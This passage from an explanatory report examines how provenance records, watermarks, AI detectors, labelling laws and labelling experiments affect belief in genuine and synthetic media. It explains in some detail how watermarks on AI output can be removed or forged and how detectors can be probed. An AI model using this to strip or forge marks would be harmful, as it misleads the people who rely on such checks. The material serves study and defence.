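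None of these flaws involves breaking the signatures themselves. In December 2026, however, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public but named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect signed records. Anyone who broke a signature method that cameras use could sign fakes in any manufacturer's name, and everyone with a genuine picture signed that way would face the same problem as Nikon's customers.

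### When the record goes missing

A file's provenance record is often gone by the time someone tries to check it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists platform re-encoding, file conversion and screenshots among the things that can remove a record, and all three can happen without an attacker.

The newspaper can prepare for this by storing a copy of the record online and hiding a reference number in the picture as a watermark. As *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* points out, a watermark holds less information than a manifest but can survive long enough to help someone find it. Software can also compute a fingerprint, a kind of hash that changes little when a picture is compressed or resized, and search a database for similar fingerprints.

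Suppose a messaging app has removed the record from the photograph and compressed the file. The watermark still leads to the newspaper's stored record, but the hash in that record matches the original file, not the compressed copy. This suggests that the file is a copy of a signed picture, but doesn't rule out that someone has altered it. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from a record, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of them required a matching hash. They propose withholding the other 40 from the public and leaving them to forensic experts, who can compare the copy with the original by eye.

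Fingerprints also produce more false matches as the database grows (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*). If two unrelated pictures had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, searching ten billion fingerprints would turn up about ten false matches.

### Witnesses who need anonymity

A press photographer may want her newspaper's name in the provenance record of a picture of a beating, but a bystander who filmed it may be afraid of the police identifying him. C2PA describes its system as opt-in, and a record doesn't have to name anyone, but it may include the time, place and device. If a phone used the same certificate for every picture, someone could also link an anonymous clip to the holiday photographs on its owner's public account. A phone can prevent this by using a new certificate each time.

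The bystander could delete the record before posting, but viewers may then discount her clip because it is unsigned. Deleting the record might not protect her either. If her app had stored a copy of it online and watermarked the clip, anyone able to read the watermark and access the copy could find the details she thought she had removed. The same feature can restore the record of a newspaper's photograph after a platform carelessly strips it.

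It is safer for the bystander to give the signed original to a journalist or lawyer, who checks it and publishes a copy with the sensitive details removed, under the newspaper's own signature. This requires the bystander to trust the journalist and readers to trust the newspaper. Harris recommended roughly this arrangement for video in general. It works without C2PA, though the signed original gives the journalist more evidence to check.

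Young and colleagues also want secure signing to work offline. Otherwise, the strongest records would be unavailable where governments cut off the network.

### A watermark in text

The mathematics of watermarks is easiest to follow in text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that takes advantage of the many points at which a language model could choose between several equally good words. (Models actually choose tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

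Before the model chooses each word, the watermarking software uses the previous word to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a favoured list and an unfavoured one. The model then gives every favoured word a slightly higher chance of being chosen. When one word is far more likely than the others, the model still uses it, so the text reads normally. Anyone who knows the procedure can later check for the watermark by rebuilding the lists and counting the favoured words, without access to the model.

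A person who knows nothing about the lists will use favoured words only as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far a passage departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list, and g is the number of favoured words in the passage. The top of the fraction is the number of favoured words beyond what chance predicts, and the bottom is the standard deviation of g.

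If half of the vocabulary is favoured, a 200-word passage would contain about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A passage with 130 has a surplus of 30, which gives a z of about 4.2. This passage counts as watermarked because its z is above 4, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues set. A person's text should exceed that threshold only about 3 times in 100,000.

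| Passage of 200 words | Favoured words | z |
|---|---|---|
| Typical text by a person | 100 | 0 |
| The example above | 130 | 4.2 |
| Average watermarked passage in the experiment | 159.5 | 8.4 |
| The same passage after somebody replaces half of its words at random | about 115 | 2.1 |

*The last row assumes that the replacements ignore the lists. Each one also changes the list for the following word, so only about a quarter of the words keep their original advantage.*

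In the experiment, the test detected 98.4 per cent of about 500 watermarked passages. Most of those it missed were predictable, such as text the model had memorised. After "Barack", for example, a model will almost always write "Obama", so that word can't carry a signal.

Watermarks are harder to remove from long texts than from short ones. Suppose a text had 1,000 words, all on the favoured lists, and an attacker who knew the lists changed 200 of them. Each change can leave both the new word and the word after it off the favoured lists, so the attacker could eliminate at most 400 favoured words. The remaining 600 would still give a z-score of 6.3.

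Even a rate of 3 in 100,000 means about 30 false accusations per million human-written texts. The real rate may be higher, because *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this z test produces more false positives than the formula predicts. Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be on the favoured list after "Barack", someone who writes the full name many times will have a surplus of favoured words, unless the test counts the pair only once.

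A correctly detected watermark can also mislead people. If a witness describes a beating in her own language and asks a chatbot to translate her statement, the translation may be strongly watermarked even though the statement is entirely true.

### Watermarks in images and video

SynthID, Google DeepMind's system, does something similar with pixels. One neural network makes changes too slight for people to notice, and a second network learns to recognise them. Because the first network works on finished images, it can mark the output of any generator. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI now also uses SynthID, along with C2PA records, according to Wu and colleagues.

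Gowal and colleagues used 10,000 photographs to test a version of SynthID that they offer to partners. They altered the photographs in 30 everyday ways, such as compression, cropping and added noise, and set the detection threshold so that the system would wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked images. It recognised 99.98 per cent of marked images after changes of random strength and 99.72 per cent after the most severe changes. The best competitor recognised 90.6 and 83.4 per cent, respectively.

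This is Google's test of its own product, and it covers ordinary handling, not deliberate attacks. But if the results are roughly right, a SynthID mark survives being sent through the messaging apps that destroy a C2PA record. In July 2026, Google's checker helped debunk a hoax photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital.

A platform that used the same threshold would still wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million genuine photographs. Watermarks can expose some fakes, but the absence of one proves very little about whether a picture is genuine. The picture may have come from a camera, from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or from somebody who removed one.

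### Removing and forging marks

Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Developers can improve the software that detects watermarks at any time, but they can't change the watermarks in images already released, so a successful attack on an old watermark threatens every image that carries it.

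For people with genuine recordings, forged watermarks are the greater danger. *Reject and Report* (2026) shows, using real photographs from an American military archive, that someone who can put a valid watermark on any picture can make an authentic photograph look AI-generated. Forged watermarks are hard to tell from real ones. In the paper's tests, one detection method caught fewer than a quarter of one type of forgery, yet it also flagged almost every blurred image with a real watermark as forged.

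Forging an AI watermark onto a real photograph creates false evidence that it is synthetic. A police officer who wants to discredit the image could then invite reporters to run it through the AI company's own checker, instead of only saying that anyone can fake a photograph.

Suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure that a photograph is genuine, then learns that it carries a watermark identifying it as synthetic. Suppose also that half of all fakes carry this mark and that the checker wrongly finds it in 1 of every 1,000 genuine photographs. If nobody forged marks, her confidence should fall to about 4 per cent. If forgers had marked 5 per cent of the genuine photographs that people dispute, it should fall only to about 66 per cent. A forged mark therefore does the most to discredit a genuine photograph when readers believe that marks can't be forged. Once readers know that they can be, a mark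 also becomes weaker evidence against actual fakes.

Gowal and colleagues suggest that the company could defend against forged marks by storing fingerprints of the images its model produces and accepting a mark only if the picture also matches one of them. A forged mark on a genuine photograph would be rejected because the photograph would match no stored fingerprint. But storing fingerprints is expensive, and the company might have to delete them after a while, which would leave older pictures unprotected.

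An attacker can discredit a genuine photograph without forging anything. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as filling in a patch of sky. The tool correctly marks the result as AI-edited, but a crude checker then labels the picture AI-generated. The people who sharpened real photographs with AI ran into the same problem by accident. A good validator would show the original beside the edited version and outline the altered patch.

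Provenance records and watermarks can also contradict each other. A provenance record that attributes an image to a human can be cryptographically valid even if AI produced every pixel, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). A picture might therefore have both a valid record from a camera and a valid watermark from an AI company. Somebody may have faked the record, forged the watermark or made a small edit with AI, and only a closer look at the picture's history can show which.

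### What detectors add

Anyone can run an AI model that adds neither provenance records nor watermarks, and detectors are the main technical defence against its output. They are trained on large collections of genuine and synthetic files to recognise statistical traces, such as odd textures or faces that change subtly between frames. Different generators leave different traces, so a detector may fail on files from a generator that was not represented in its training data. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, call this problem the field's central open challenge.

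Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95 per cent accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Even if a detector were 95 per cent accurate on both synthetic and genuine files, half of the files it flagged would be genuine if only one file in twenty were synthetic. Ready-made detectors do worse, with precision below 70 per cent on difficult test sets.

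Attackers can also learn a detector's weaknesses from its answers. In one Microsoft experiment, 41 per cent of attacks succeeded at first, but this fell to 2 per cent after the researchers trained the detector on attacked images. Such training protects against the attacks it includes. The researchers also advise against publishing confidence scores, because an attacker can learn much more from a score than from a "real" or "fake" label.

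As detectors improve, people trust them more and so take their remaining mistakes more seriously. Young and colleagues worry most about missed fakes, but the same applies to genuine footage that a respected detector wrongly flags. A liar can also exploit a detector that works perfectly by asking an AI model for a close imitation of a genuine photograph, running the imitation through the detector, and publishing the result as if it were about the original.

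### Who must label what, and from when

The European Union, California and China now require companies to mark synthetic media.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide generative AI | Mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-made | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes | Disclose that AI made or altered them | 2 August 2026 |
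| California, SB 942 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in all output, offer a visible one, and give the public a checking tool | August 2026 |
| California, AB 853 | Large online platforms | Look for provenance data, keep it where feasible and let users inspect it | January 2027 |
| California, AB 853 | Sites that host AI models | Stop knowingly offering models that add no disclosure | January 2027 |
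| California, AB 853 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they capture | Devices produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |
| China, labelling measures | Services that generate or distribute synthetic content | Add visible labels and hidden ones | 1 September 2025 |

The December date for older systems in the EU comes from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Wu and colleagues report that the European Commission published a code of practice on marking on 10 June and guidelines on 20 July. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with Article 50. Breaking that article can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

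The dates for California's law come from Young and colleagues, who gave them in January 2026, when legislators were still amending it. The law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues reply that a determined attacker can remove any existing mark. The research on removal supports their claim, although Microsoft has an interest in lenient rules.

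They also object that the duty on platforms might cover any widely used format, including the unsigned data that cameras have long attached to photographs. Anyone can edit that data in seconds, so a platform that displayed it next to signed records could make a false date look as reliable as a signed one.

China's measures require more of platforms than the others do. If a platform finds a hidden label in a file, it must tell viewers that the content is synthetic. If it finds no label but detects traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected to be synthetic. A platform could therefore cast doubt on a genuine video because a detector made a mistake. The measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously. An honest label does not excuse a false claim. Chinese authorities detained a man who had published a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, although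 the post carried an AI label.

Almost all of these duties concern synthetic content. They will increase the number of fakes that carry marks, but people who run freely available models on their own computers can still leave the marks out, so an unmarked picture could be real or synthetic. Only California's rule for device makers is designed to help people show that a recording is real. It doesn't apply until 2028, and the phones people already own will remain in use for years after that.

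## Whether labels and credentials help people believe genuine material

Most of the new laws concern marks on synthetic media. Such a mark can help someone with a genuine photograph only indirectly, if it leads people to assume that unmarked pictures are real. A credential, such as a signed provenance record or a news agency's credit line, directly supports the photograph's authenticity. Researchers have tested AI labels far more often than credentials, mostly to see whether the labels make people doubt fakes.

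### What a label does to the item that carries it

In an early test of AI labels, published in 2024, Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain and labelled some of them "AI-generated". People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI model had written them. Labelling a headline "false" lowered its rating about three times as much. Participants didn't think the two labels meant the same thing, but they assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision. A journalist's true headline therefore lost some credibility if it was labelled "AI-generated" by mistake.

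Later experiments had mostly similar results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on an article and found that it made the article seem less accurate. The participants were a random sample of British adults, who represent the public better than the volunteers in most such studies. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but also made people less likely to believe the posts containing them, even when the posts were true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which the label lowered trust in correct science posts and made false ones more credible. The finding about false posts conflicts with most other studies and needs to be replicated.

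An AI label seems to be as convincing on a genuine picture as on an AI-generated one. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images made people think humans had played less part in creating them, whether or not AI had been involved. The labels didn't change how true people thought the images were. So someone who gets an AI label attached to a real photograph of a beating could persuade viewers that AI made the picture, though those viewers might still accept that the beating happened.

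A label's effect also depends on context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people the same human-written Airbnb profiles, attributed either to a person or to AI. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. Social media feeds mix human and AI content, so mistakenly labelling a genuine post as AI is likely to lower trust in it.

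Labels have less effect on arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages changed people's views about equally in all three groups. Readers can weigh an argument without trusting its author, but the value of a photograph of a beating as evidence depends on how it was made, which is what the label describes.

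### What happens to the pictures beside it

When a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, people become more likely to believe the headlines without warnings, apparently because they assume somebody has checked them. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. If AI labels work the same way, they should make people more likely to believe genuine photographs, but also any fakes that weren't labeled.

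Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 posts, half with authentic news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and said whether the event shown had taken place. Some participants saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

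Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Belief in the authentic photographs rose by 2.4 points. Belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by 1.1 points, but that rise and the difference between the two gains could both be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence that labelling fakes helps people believe genuine pictures, though the effect is small. Six of the nine unlabelled posts were genuine, so someone who knew how the researchers had assigned the labels should have gone from 50 to 67 per cent sure that an average unlabelled post was genuine. Belief probably rose much less than that because participants did not know how many fakes had been left unlabelled.

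*The Unintended Consequences* also found that labelling only some AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union about the claims in posts rather than the pictures. The 24 posts they saw paired true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images in equal numbers. The table gives the effect of adding AI labels to the feed.

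| Post | Effect of labels on people's judgements |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More people correctly rejected it (84.9% instead of 82.1%) |
| True claim, AI image | Odds of believing it fell by about a fifth |
| False claim, human-made image | Odds of rejecting it fell by about a seventh |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

*The changes in odds follow from the paper's regression results.*

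The last row matters most for genuine evidence, and labels didn't help there. Participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels (d′ = 0.41) than without them (d′ = 0.47). They leaned towards answering "false" overall (c = 0.47), and labels didn't significantly change that either. People seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, so they were more willing to believe a false caption under a real photograph. Most of the fake pictures of police violence in Catalonia were old photographs with new captions. AI labels wouldn't have marked these, and might have made them more convincing.

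The two experiments are compatible because a viewer can become slightly more confident that a photograph shows a real event without becoming more confident that the caption describes it correctly.

### How many fakes get a label

People can infer something from a missing label only if platforms label most fakes. Three audits uploaded AI-generated images and videos to test whether platforms would label them.

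| Audit | Test posts | Share labelled | Lowest and highest platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | 33% | Pinterest highest, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files, each posted on several platforms | Varied by platform | Instagram 14%, LinkedIn and Pinterest 67% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 | 61% | X 41%, Instagram 82% |

The news site Indicator ran the earliest of these tests, described in *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. When Indicator repeated the test, every platform except Instagram had improved. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised.

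*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), the third audit, used ten AI tools to generate files. Instagram's rise from 14 to 82 per cent is hard to interpret because the two audits used different files and the later one included only 17 uploads to Instagram. Nearly all the generated files contained a machine-readable signal that AI had made them, so the platforms could have labelled almost all of them.

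These tests used files whose signals were intact when they were uploaded, and real posts are labelled less often. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of the resulting posts by eye. Of the 43 realistic synthetic posts they found, 14 carried a platform's label. An earlier audit, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found labels on 42 per cent of the AI content it collected from TikTok in a first round and 59 per cent in a second, and on 3 of 13 AI posts on Instagram.

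If platforms label 61 per cent of synthetic posts and no genuine ones, a missing label should multiply the odds that a post is genuine by about 2.6. If they label only a third of synthetic posts, as they did for posts about floods and wars, the odds should rise by a factor of 1.5. A missing label is therefore less informative for floods and wars, where people most need to know what is real.

None of the three audits tested a signed photograph from a camera, so they don't show directly how platforms treat genuine credentials. But when Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts again, most of the original provenance signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could still read. A platform that strips the provenance record from an AI image probably strips it from a news photograph too. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the C2PA standard, told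 Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. YouTube displays "Captured with a camera" when a video's record supports it, but puts the label in the description, where many viewers will never look.

### What a credential does for a genuine picture

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how people respond when they do see the records. They showed 595 American and British social media users a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Participants rated how much they trusted each one and how much they agreed with a claim about what it showed. They then rated everything a second time in the same feed, where every picture now had an icon that opened its history.

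About half of the participants saw only complete records. The others saw some records marked "incomplete", which can happen when somebody edits a picture with software that doesn't update the record, and some marked "invalid", which means somebody has tampered with the record. The researchers left these words unexplained because platforms seldom explain new labels.

| State of the record | Trust in honest posts | Belief in their true claims | Trust in deceptive posts |
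|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, like every other record in the feed | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 |
| Complete, in a feed where some records were faulty | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 |

*Changes on a five-point scale after the records appeared. The changes for honest posts in the top row could be chance.*

Complete records barely achieved what their designers hoped. They exposed deceptive composites, which are pictures assembled from two or more others, and lowered trust in them by about 0.7 points. They significantly raised trust in honest posts only when other posts in the feed had faulty records, which made the complete ones look better by comparison.

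Faulty records lowered trust in honest posts much more than complete records raised it. The two large drops each come from a single news article, so their exact size means little. A fairer comparison is with participants who saw the same articles with complete records. Relative to theirs, trust fell by 0.48 points more for the article with the incomplete record and by 1.13 points more for the one with the invalid record. An incomplete record made no detectable difference to trust in a deceptive composite, perhaps because the complete record had already revealed the splicing.

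Participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. They rated their understanding of the icons at 4.1 out of 5, yet one couldn't tell whether "invalid" meant that the picture had failed a check or that the check hadn't worked. Several wanted traffic-light colours to show what they should trust. Feng and colleagues point out that a hostile user could deliberately break records to make authentic pictures look untrustworthy. Verification can also fail without hostile intent. The image that Arizona's Secretary of State signed stopped passing verification within a year, though nobody had touched it.

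News agency credits are a much simpler credential, and readers have seen them for decades. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California. The article included either the original agency photograph or a close AI imitation, each with or without a line giving its source. Participants then had to say whether the picture was AI-generated.

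Without a credit, 47.2 per cent of people said the real photograph was AI, compared with 45.8 per cent for the unlabelled imitation. When the real photograph carried a credit to a reputable agency and a named photographer, 42.9 per cent still said it was AI. Each group had about 720 people, so that improvement could be chance. Many readers may not have noticed the credit, or may have forgotten it by the time they were asked. Participants also couldn't answer "don't know", which pushed people who had never thought about the picture into guessing.

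People who thought the picture was AI were also about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief caused the difference, but they didn't assign beliefs at random, and readers who already dislike an outlet may be quicker to think its pictures are fake. The credit had little effect on sign-ups, which ranged from 36.5 to 39.3 per cent across the four groups.

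### Fuller credits, and labels that are wrong

Some designers think the problem with labels is that they reduce a picture's history to one word. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) built a social media feed where people who post AI-assisted pictures say what they changed, how and why. Users can also attach the original and mark the altered area. A detector checks pictures for undeclared AI use, and each profile shows how often its owner has declared using AI.

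Fifteen viewers examined nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, three with AI-generated images, three with AI-edited images and three with original images. Afterwards, they rated the credibility of an example of each kind. The original averaged 4.27 out of 5, the edited image 2.33 and the generated image 1.53. Every viewer found the original more credible than the generated image.

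That is the right order, but the credits may not have caused it, because nobody saw the same posts without credits and the pictures differed in other ways. In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. One viewer trusted a post about graves less after learning that AI had enhanced the picture, because the editing seemed unnecessary.

The 15 people who wrote credits made honest mistakes. One selected "audio cleanup" for three still pictures, and three supplied links to AI chats about a different picture. Creators also described identical edits differently, from "scene simulation" to "visual enhancement". A genuine photograph with an inaccurate or confusing history could lose credibility, much as the honest article with an incomplete record did.

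One viewer asked, "What if AI is wrong?" and worried that the detector might mistake real content for AI. In a test before the study, it did so for 9 of 200 real images (4.5 per cent), and it caught only 54 per cent of the AI-generated or AI-edited ones. The viewers saw none of the AI images that the detector had missed, because the researchers chose only from those it had flagged.

Suppose a platform ran this detector on 1,000 images, 50 of them synthetic, and labelled everything it flagged. It would label 27 fakes and about 43 genuine photographs. If a label reduced belief in genuine photographs as much as it did for the AI images in the German experiment, belief in each of those 43 would fall by about 9 points. Belief in the 907 unlabelled genuine photographs would rise by about 2.4 points. Genuine photographs would be believed more on average, but the mislabelled ones would be believed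 less, and compressed phone footage is more likely than most material to be mislabelled.

Platforms can mistakenly label genuine material as AI-made. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had appeared on their own photographs. YouTube now lets creators remove labels that its internal detector applied. Chatbots can make the same mistake about unlabeled material. Grok reportedly told users that Netanyahu's genuine café video was AI-made.

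People can suspect labelling errors even where there are none. In one of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' groups, every label was correct, yet 48.9 per cent of participants said they thought some human-made images were wrongly labelled. The question itself may have suggested this to them. Another group saw wrong labels on a third of the posts, and those labels had no significant effect on belief in true claims with genuine photographs. But the comparison also included genuine photographs that were correctly left unlabelled, which would have made any drop in belief for the mislabelled ones look smaller.

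### Who is left without a credential

In these experiments, a complete record was the only mark that significantly raised belief in the genuine item carrying it. It raised belief by about 5 per cent of the scale, roughly twice the gain for authentic photographs when the fakes beside them were labelled. A broken record lowered belief by far more, between 11 and 31 per cent of the scale. AI labels mainly lower belief in whatever carries them, including true posts and mislabelled photographs. They are still more selective than a general warning, which tends to lower belief in everything.

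The people who can supply complete records are mostly people audiences were already inclined to believe. A newspaper can buy suitable cameras, keep its software up to date and fix a record that breaks. Creators using LeeYouk and Karahalios's system took a median of 17 minutes to prepare three posts, and 11 of the 15 thought the effort added credibility. Someone who has just filmed a police beating and is afraid of losing her phone won't take that long, and the app she uses may strip any record her phone made.

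None of these experiments tested how signed pictures affect belief in an unsigned one beside them. In Feng and colleagues' second feed, every post had a record of some kind. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on headlines by Pennycook and colleagues, as described by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Warnings on some headlines made people believe unmarked headlines more, but this effect disappeared when the researchers added "Verified" labels to some of the headlines without warnings. If pictures work the same way, a bystander's unsigned clip would gain a little credibility while platforms mark only fakes, and lose it once they also mark genuine material.
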